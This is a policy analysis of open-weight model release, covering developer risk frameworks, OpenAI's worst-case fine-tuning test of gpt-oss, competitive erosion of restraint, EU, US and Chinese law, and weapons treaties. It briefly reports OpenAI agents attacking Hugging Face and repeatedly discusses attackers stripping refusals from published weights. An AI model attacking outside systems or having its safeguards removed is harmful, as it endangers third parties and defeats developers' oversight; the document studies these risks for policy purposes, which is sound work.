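The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, wrote a general risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which are outcomes the authors consider unacceptable. A model in the yellow zone needs identity checks on users, limits on the service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of how people use it. Tse and colleagues observe that all three depend on control that a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

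Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, therefore wrote a companion framework for open-weight models. It keeps the same red lines but treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them all. They recommend that developers publish the weights without restriction only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone removed the safeguards or trained the model for harm. For a model in the yellow zone, they recommend releasing it in stages or only to approved users, and for one in the red zone, suspending the release.

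This is the clearest published rule on when to withhold weights, and staff of Z.ai, a leading Chinese open-weight developer, helped write it. However, its provisions are recommendations to developers in general, so Z.ai could depart from them without breaking a promise.

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so its policy has mattered more for what the company trains and how it guards its service than for open release. Google DeepMind keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes a smaller family called Gemma. OpenAI's researchers cite the 2024 Gemma report and Meta's report on Llama 3 as examples of developers using how often a model refused unsafe requests to estimate the possible harm from releasing it openly.

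### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model in biology and cybersecurity, rather than counting refusals. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's framework tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the High level for that risk.

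The team compared its altered version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to check absolute risk, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to check marginal risk. It used o3 for absolute risk because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below High. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

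The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did about as well as o3 on average on four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and none of the models OpenAI tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

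The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the other open-weight models it was compared with, and it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI accepts that the release may have added a little to the biological capability already available to the public. But OpenAI did not alter the other models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller.

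OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and says the results contributed to its decision to release. The study has obvious weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own model, most of the tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones, and some margins of error were several points wide. An attacker with more money or better methods might also get more from the weights, now or in several years. Even so, a developer that runs such a test has a reason for its decision that outsiders can examine and dispute.

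The researchers did not expect the same approach to work indefinitely. If progress continued at a similar pace, they thought even small open-weight models might reach the High level, and developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

### How rarely other developers run such tests

Paskov and colleagues argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models, which may help explain why only one of the 37 open-weight families in their review met all four of their standards. Some developers may test more than they disclose, so actual practice may be somewhat better than this result indicates. But undisclosed tests give governments and other developers no reason to trust a release.

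Tse and colleagues cite the same review and recommend that developers simulate what a determined attacker could do to the weights, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare each model with the tools people already have. They also want developers to test again whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes.

The shortage of testing undermines developers' release decisions more than any flaw in the frameworks does, because a company cannot sensibly decide whether to withhold a model it has not properly tested. Companies could fix this. One has already paid for a worst-case study and published the results, and a larger developer could do the same for a small fraction of what it spends on training.

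### How the baseline rises

Even careful testing can lead to a bad outcome if every developer compares its model only with models that are already public. The comparison makes sense for a single release, and OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

The difficulty is that small increases in risk compound over repeated releases. Suppose every developer is willing to publish a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by up to a tenth relative to the best public model. If the chance starts at 0.003, as in the earlier invented example, eight successive releases at that limit would more than double it, to about 0.0064, without any developer breaking its rule.

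OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to dangerous levels without any single clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to review periodically whether the general rise in capability should change their thresholds.

Some companies' rules still allow the baseline to move. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk", its highest level, if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. But a company can easily argue that a second model adds almost no risk if a similar one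 is already public, so this condition may not prevent much.

Meta's earlier framework had a comparable weakness. A forum commentary on it, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, explains that Meta would stop developing a model only if it could not reduce the danger and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model no longer meets the second condition once a competitor publishes a similar one. Meta also stated in the framework's introduction that it applied only to future models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. A company a few months behind could thus publish a model more capable than anything that worried it a year earlier, without the framework applying.

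Tse and colleagues propose lighter checks for open-weight models well below the closed frontier and the most intensive checks for models above it. As closed models improve, the same level of hacking or biological ability would come to qualify for lighter checks, even though it would be no less dangerous.

It would be better for developers to set a fixed threshold of ability and publish no weights above it, whatever anyone else has released. This rule would be simple to write, but it works only as long as every capable developer respects it. A company that keeps to it after a rival has crossed the threshold loses users and prevents little harm. OpenAI's exception for rivals is hard to defend as a safety measure, but it accurately reflects these incentives.

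### Why one release is enough

Suppose ten developers can each build a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each independently withholds it with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten withhold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least one releases a dangerous model about two times in three, even though each is quite cautious. If the same ten face this choice with three successive generations of models, the chance that none of them ever releases one falls to about 0.04.

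The 0.9 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. It certainly differs between companies, and the least cautious one has a large effect on the result. The assumption of independence matters just as much. Developers see the same incidents, read each other's test results and in many cases answer to the same government, which would make their decisions more alike. But a developer also gains more from releasing when the others hold back, because it then has no competition for users who want open weights. The table shows how much the result can change.

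| Assumption about the ten developers | Chance that all withhold |
|---|---|
| Each withholds with probability 0.9, independently | 0.35 |
| Nine withhold with probability 0.9 and one with 0.5, independently | 0.19 |
| Each withholds with probability 0.99, independently | 0.90 |
| Half the time, alarming evidence raises each one's probability to 0.99; otherwise it is 0.81 | 0.51 |
| All ten always make the same decision, and withhold nine times in ten | 0.90 |
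| Exactly one always releases, and each is equally likely to be that one | 0 |

In every row except the second and third, each developer withholds nine times in ten on average, yet the chance that nobody releases ranges from zero to 0.90. The row with alarming evidence is perhaps the most useful for policy. When the evidence is alarming, the chance that everyone withholds is about 0.90, and most releases happen when the evidence is reassuring. If the tests are good, a release does the least harm in those cases. Shared and reliable testing could therefore achieve a lot without making any developer more cautious in general, but developers mostly lack the evidence it would provide.

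There are signs that competition can push developers toward either caution or openness. Moonshot and Tencent announced limits on cybersecurity training within about a month of each other, which suggests that caution can spread between competitors, though public concern about hacking may have moved both. Meta, by contrast, uses openness to distinguish itself. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, contrasts the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their main models closed. A company with that strategy is unlikely to withhold its models nine times in ten.

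Nothing outside the companies yet makes up for these differences. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish, with very little evaluation, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Tech Policy Press reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

The developers who can build a model are more likely to all withhold its weights when there are few of them. If there are three, and each withholds with probability 0.9, the chance that all withhold is about 0.73. This is roughly the situation when a new ability first appears, and the companies at the frontier do keep the weights of their strongest models private, if only because they want to sell access. The number of capable developers then grows, and within months one of them publishes. Premise 5 is too strong if "always" means immediately and at every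 level of ability, but the record since 2024 fits well with the weaker claim that somebody will publish a comparable model before long.

### How long voluntary restraint lasts

Developers can also reverse a decision to withhold a model or a promise to be careful. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

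The pledge was about developing models, and Anthropic still does not publish Claude's weights, so the change is only one case and not direct evidence about open release. It matters because Anthropic has long presented itself as a company that puts safety first, yet it decided that keeping the promise would put it at too great a disadvantage while others carried on. Its new condition resembles OpenAI's exception for rivals. Both companies will restrain themselves as long as doing so does not put them too far behind, so their restraint is weakest when competition is closest.

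OpenAI's conduct in August 2026, however, shows that a company can stop expensive work on its own initiative, at least for a while. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it worked on those safeguards. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause.

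The same episode shows that such policies can be incomplete when a developer needs them. The April 2025 framework had a Critical level but did not yet specify what OpenAI would do when a model reached it, and the company was preparing another version when Astra came close to that level. A developer that finishes a rule under pressure, with a valuable model waiting, is likely to write one that suits it better than a rule someone else wrote beforehand. The later rule may also be better informed, since OpenAI knew far more about Astra's abilities in August 2026 than anyone could have known 16 months earlier.

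All this supports the modest form of the first conclusion, that developer safeguards cannot be enough on their own. It does not support the stronger claim that the developer route has failed, because keeping the strongest models closed still delays public access to their capabilities by several months, and a worst-case test can stop a developer from publishing a model it had underestimated. But developers cannot set a lasting limit on what the public can download, because every capable developer would have to respect it, including those that gain most from ignoring it.

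The value of a months-long delay depends on what other people do with the time. Tse and colleagues include a society's ability to withstand harm in their method for setting thresholds, so the same model may be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another. A software company with early access to a strong model can fix many flaws in six months, but that is very little time to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. No developer can impose that requirement by holding back a model.

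## What national law requires of an open-weight release

Governments can order companies to hold back a model they would rather release, which is why premise 6 expects more of states than of developers. A government can regulate companies on its own territory and products in its own market without a treaty. The European Union already has binding rules for the largest models. The United States has mostly left release decisions to developers, and in October 2026 China published a draft that would put the release of its leading models under export control. All three make some exception for openness or for technology that is already public, and the effect of each approach depends heavily on how broad its exception is.

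### Where the European exemption ends

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It applies to anyone who puts such a model on the European market, including by offering it for download, wherever they are based. Providers must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model and the provider publishes the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

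The waiver does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. The provider must then test the model (including by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta has said that it used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, so a new open model trained with that much computation would not qualify for the waiver.

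The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, and agree to consider how they will release the model. That promise is demanding for a company that publishes weights, because fine-tuning easily undoes refusals. A signatory that cannot make the risk acceptable is not supposed to put the model on the market. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the chapter could permit a release that a stricter company would rule out.

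The duty to protect weights from theft ends once the provider publishes them. The chapter also waives that duty for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so a strong open release lowers the security that the Code requires for weaker closed models.

Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by the Act but must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Most of the companies that publish the most capable weights have therefore not signed, and the Commission has to examine their safeguards case by case.

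### What an order to withdraw can achieve

The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it has serious and well-supported concerns about the model. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers in August 2026.

An order of this kind can work well on a closed model, as an American case shows. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

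No provider can recall a model that people have downloaded. The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a provider can do none of these to a copy on someone else's computer. A recall order would therefore achieve little more than a voluntary withdrawal, except that it would give European businesses a strong reason to stop using the model.

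Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removes them from a large model and shares the result will not normally have any of a provider's duties, although other laws may apply.

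### American policy towards open models

Two successive American administrations decided against restricting open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits and recommended that the government monitor the models instead. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called on the government to encourage open models while leaving each release to the developer. A federal order of June 2026 created the voluntary safety review, which apparently excludes open-weight models. None of these measures requires developers to do anything before publishing a model's weights.

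The US government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted all published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open model. A company could therefore have published its weights without a licence, even if it would have needed one to send them to a customer abroad.

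The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so no one saw what companies would have done. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 in a new rule on chips, where it wrote that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The exclusion follows a general principle of American export law, which does not normally cover published technology. A licence cannot keep from a foreign buyer what is already online. There is also a constitutional reason, because requiring a licence to publish may restrict speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code without a licence, and a federal court agreed that such code was protected speech. In 2000 the government began to allow publication of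 such code if the author notified officials. It is less clear whether a court would treat weights as speech, since people run them rather than read them.

### Whether the state laws reach foreign developers

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes no exception for open weights, but the state cannot use it to block a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same computing threshold, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

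These thresholds miss the open-weight models that matter most for misuse. According to ChinaTalk (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by October 20, 2026 had reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of California's threshold. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are therefore outside California's law, whether or not the state could collect a fine from a company in Beijing. The European threshold is ten times lower and should catch the largest Chinese models, though a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking might fall below it and escape regulation unless the Commission designates it.

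An advantage of a computing threshold is that developers know in advance whether they will cross it. But it measures how much computing a company used for training, and Chinese developers have had to get more capability from less computing.

The United States currently has more influence over these developers through chips than through any rule on models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work even though publication brings a loss of control, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious chokepoint because a developer needs it before it has anything to publish. Under the November rule, chips for a data centre anywhere in the world need a licence if the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

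The rule may already be affecting releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already behind schedule and could slip into 2027 or later because of the restrictions. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed people. Z.ai is also working with Huawei on domestic chips. The rule would delay a closed model as much as an open one, and it requires nothing of a developer that has enough computing power.

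### From Xi's speech to the draft catalogue

China is the hardest test of premise 6, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He concludes that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China users, goodwill and possibly cloud customers, and put pressure on American companies' prices.

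On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster thinks they read too much into one line, because Xi went on to say that AI must stay secure and controllable, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might lead to a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors its internet closely.

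Before the speech, the Ministry of Commerce had held a month of meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report of July 8 carried by The Straits Times. People familiar with the talks said the participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. Basic tools would need only a filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive models at all, or could offer them only within China.

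The ministry published its draft on October 16, jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The licence requirement covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
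- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, safety, training efficiency or number of calls from users.

No Chinese model meets the first condition yet. ChinaTalk counts four that meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and notes that a developer could design its next model to stay just under the limit. GLM-5.3 is good at hacking but has far fewer than two trillion parameters, so it would need a licence only if it placed high enough in a ranking or came under another entry. The ranking condition is broad enough to catch many models, but the draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

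Several entries in the draft concern misuse directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology for finding software flaws with AI would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks. The draft would also ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by altering their genes or passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures. None of the AI entries in Akin's summary mentions biological ability, so a model that could explain such techniques would need a licence only because of its size, its ranking or some other reason.

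The ban on malicious-code technology may also not cover general-purpose models. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, suggests that it may matter whether a system is built specifically or mainly for sensitive settings. A model that writes ordinary programs and could also write malicious ones might not count as such a system.

### What the draft exempts

The draft exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Developers who want to publish a restricted model for the first time would get simplified treatment, such as an automatic licence. In answers to questions about the draft, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises that such exports can essentially go ahead as soon as the company files. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy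 Institute, said the practical meaning of this was unclear, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

If Chinese officials can refuse a filing, China would have a power to stop releases before publication that neither the EU nor the United States routinely has. If they must accept every filing, the government gets a record of what companies publish but no control over it. Akin notes that the simplified treatment is available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish something on the banned list.

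Under the ministry's rules, foreigners could use a restricted model through a Chinese company's website or paid interface without a licence. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the company can still filter and monitor what they do. Requiring a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own servers also makes sense. But publishing the weights would need only an automatic licence. A ministry concerned mainly with misuse would presumably examine publication more closely than a sale to one known customer.

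### Misuse, secrets and national advantage

The ministry gives misuse as a reason. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the ministry's spokesperson warning that non-state actors or malicious entities could acquire technology for generating malicious code and threaten "the shared security of humanity". This is close to the concern behind Western safety frameworks. But the warning concerns a few cyber entries and does not explain why a model should need a licence because it is widely used or efficient to train.

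Other parts of the draft fit better with the aim of protecting China's technological lead. The ministry says it will promptly remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for guarding trade secrets, but a model that can help with an attack is still dangerous after a better one appears. ChinaTalk classes the entry on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property and those on cyber capabilities as mainly protecting state security, though it adds that Xi himself does not treat the two as separate.

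Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a similar view from Chinese analysts, who say updating the catalogue is necessary for national security and for "preventing the outflow of core technologies". The same draft covers solar panel manufacturing, where China leads the world and weapons misuse is unlikely to be the main concern. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors read the choice of industries as a signal that steadier relations with the West would not keep Beijing from acting.

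A rule written mainly for another purpose can still reduce misuse, but that purpose affects how officials apply it. A government that wants Chinese models to spread will approve a release that brings users and prestige unless the danger is obvious, and one that wants to guard secrets may block a harmless model because it contains a clever design.

### Since the comment period closed

Comments on the draft closed on November 15. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended it as a routine exercise. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The thresholds, exemptions and automatic licences could still change.

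One part has applied since October 16. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, which includes licensing them for use abroad. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. At least in the first days, registration did not prevent publication. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both registered by October 22 and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

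Companies have still become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They link this, and the limits that Tencent and Moonshot put on their models' hacking skills, to the proposed ban and other signals from the government. The timing only partly supports this link, because Moonshot probably announced its limits before the draft appeared, and Z.ai had already held back GLM-5.3 in August. The summer's talks, the hacking incidents of those months, or both may have influenced these two companies. Alibaba also stands to earn more from a model that customers can use only through its own service.

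The draft national rule may have persuaded Alibaba to keep its weights private, a step no voluntary framework had asked it to take. It may also have had the opposite effect on other developers. ChinaTalk points out that because the exemption covers anything already public, developers have a reason to release large models quickly, before the catalogue becomes final.

### The exemptions compared

| | Exception for openness | What still applies to an open-weight developer | What remains uncovered |
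|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No documentation duties for open models below the systemic-risk level | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports above 10²⁵ operations or after designation | Capable models trained with less computing and not designated; most altered copies |
| US, 2025 export rule (rescinded) | Published weights excluded entirely | Nothing | Every open-weight model |
| California | None | Public reports and incident reports above 10²⁶ operations | Every Chinese model released by October 20, 2026 |
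| China (draft) | Public AI technology excluded; automatic licences for publishing restricted technology | A filing before release; no simplified route for banned technology | Everything already public; models below the thresholds and outside the other entries |

Exempting technology that is already public gives up little control, because an export licence cannot recall it. Exempting the act of publishing gives up much more, because that is the last moment when a state could use its control. The American rule of 2025 did not distinguish between the two. The Chinese draft does, at least on paper, because it requires a licence for new releases, even if the licence is to be granted automatically. The European exemption is the narrowest. It relieves small open models of paperwork but does not cover the largest ones. However, the Commission does not approve models in advance, and it can order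 a withdrawal only after it has found a serious concern, by which time people may have had the weights for months.

These laws support a limited version of premise 6. A state can require tests a developer would rather skip, punish a company that publishes anyway, and cut off the chips needed for its next model. A voluntary framework can't do any of this to a competitor. But each government has chosen thresholds or exemptions that let most current open-weight releases through, and none can bind a developer that has no business within its reach. China could stop more of the leading releases than any other government, but its ministry has so far promised to approve them on filing.

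## What existing weapons treaties already require of states

National laws allow most open-weight releases, but a government that permits one may still owe duties to other countries under the weapons treaties. If those duties already cover model weights, supporters of the second conclusion need better enforcement more than new law. The treaties require states to stop private people from making biological and chemical weapons, and some of the wording is broad enough to cover help given as information. But the treaties don't mention AI models, and no court or treaty body appears to have decided whether a state can violate them by letting a company publish one.

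The table sets out the main duties under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and Security Council Resolution 1540.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Does it cover information and software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article I | States parties | Never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons | No, only agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery |
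| BWC, Article III | States parties | Transfer none of these to anyone, and help no state or international organisation to get them | Not as a transfer, but probably as a form of help |
| BWC, Article IV | States parties | Prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on their territory or under their control | Only if a state considers such controls necessary |
| CWC, Article I | States parties | Never make or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to | Probably, as a form of help |
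| CWC, Article VII | States parties | Forbid people and companies to do what the state itself may not | Probably, for the same reason |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Give non-state actors no support, outlaw their weapons work, and control related materials | Yes, for technology on a relevant list |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I covers germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. An ordinary language model is none of these things. Even a model retrained on dangerous biology would be hard to classify as equipment, because it would help its user make an agent rather than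 deliver one.

Article III bans transfers of these items to any recipient, including private individuals. It also bans assistance "in any way", which could include advice or software. But the treaty text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bans assistance only to "any State, group of States or international organizations", a list that does not include lone attackers or terrorist groups.

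Article IV fills part of the gap by requiring each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Prevention requires more than a criminal law that applies after the event, but the article leaves the choice of measures to each state. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, notes that these measures range from legislation to codes of conduct, and that states often apply them by overseeing laboratories. A government could conclude that it must also control model weights, but the article does not clearly require that conclusion.

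Article X of the convention gives states the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes. A government could cite this to defend open release, since most people who ask a model about biology have peaceful reasons.

States have gone further than the wording of Article III. Smith and colleagues report that national export controls cover a growing volume of life-science transfers, particularly of software and technology. These controls show that governments can treat information as part of the problem, though the usual exemption for published technology limits their reach.

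### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans assistance more broadly. Under Article I, a state may not help "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention forbids, so the ban can cover giving information to a private individual. A model is still not a chemical weapon, because the convention's definition covers toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions.

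Article VII extends the ban to companies. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and must pass criminal laws to that effect. A company is a legal person, so its government should already have made it a crime for the company to help someone make a chemical weapon. The state must also apply these laws to its own citizens abroad.

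It is hard to decide what counts as help. A chemistry textbook may be useful to an attacker, but few people would say the convention forbids textbooks. A model can help more than a textbook because it can answer questions about a user's own failed experiment, but its developer also offers it to everyone, for any purpose. Article I does not specify whether the helper must know what the other person intends, and whether offering a model to millions of users counts as help depends almost entirely on the answer.

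### Resolution 1540

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) applies to every UN member, including the few that have not joined the conventions. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution is legally binding because the Council adopted it, unanimously, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* suggests that the United States preferred a resolution to treaty amendments because amendments could have meant long and politically complicated negotiations.

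States must not give any support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws against weapons work by these actors, including attempts and assistance. They must also set up effective domestic controls to prevent the weapons from spreading, including appropriate controls over related materials.

The resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use these weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers them or they are on a national control list. "Technology" could easily include model weights, but WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* points out that neither the resolution nor its monitoring committee requires any particular list, so each state can choose its own. A state that has never listed model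 weights can argue that it has no duty to control them.

China's draft catalogue could change this for China. If the final version lists the weights of large models, any weights that could help someone make a weapon would arguably become related materials. China would then have to apply "appropriate" controls to them, and other states could ask whether an automatic licence to publish is appropriate.

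The resolution can also be read more broadly, without relying on lists. Because it introduces related materials with the word "including", they may be only one example of what states have to control, and the general duty to prevent proliferation may reach further. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution was "conceived and received as enforceable international law", which gives some support to taking the general duty seriously. But the UN Security Council affirmed in the preamble that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in materials, equipment and technology. The narrower reading is probably safer, since governments that accepted the resolution in 2004 can hardly have expected it to cover any general-purpose technology that might help an attacker.

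### A published model and a foreign attacker

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model, and the company's government knows about the release and does nothing. A man in another country removes the refusals from his copy and uses it while trying to make a pathogen. The police arrest him before he releases anything. Both countries are parties to the two conventions.

The company's decision does not automatically count as its government's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up articles on state responsibility in 2001 that courts often treat as existing law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for its own institutions and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. General encouragement of open models, which both the American and Chinese governments have given, falls well short of that. A state could,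 however, be responsible for a model released by a government laboratory. This could apply to Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, which come from an institute that belongs to a government research council.

The government might still have assisted the attacker by allowing the release. The BWC's ban on assistance almost certainly does not apply, because he is a private person. The CWC's ban could apply if he had been making a chemical weapon, and the question would then be what the government had to know to violate it. The closest rules on knowledge come from other areas of law. The Commission's rule on helping another state requires the helper to know the circumstances of the wrongful act. In its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the International Court of Justice held that a state is not complicit in genocide unless it at least knows what the perpetrators intend.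 Neither the government nor the company had heard of the attacker, so neither assisted him by either standard. A company that kept helping a customer after learning of his plans would be in a much weaker legal position.

The case against the publishing state is stronger on the duty to prevent, but under the BWC that duty falls mainly on the attacker's own country. Article IV concerns weapons work on a state's own territory or under its control, and the attacker worked in his home country. His government had the clearest duty to stop him, and largely did so by arresting him. Resolution 1540 provides a better argument against the publishing state, because the controls it requires must also cover exports. But that argument has the same problem with lists.

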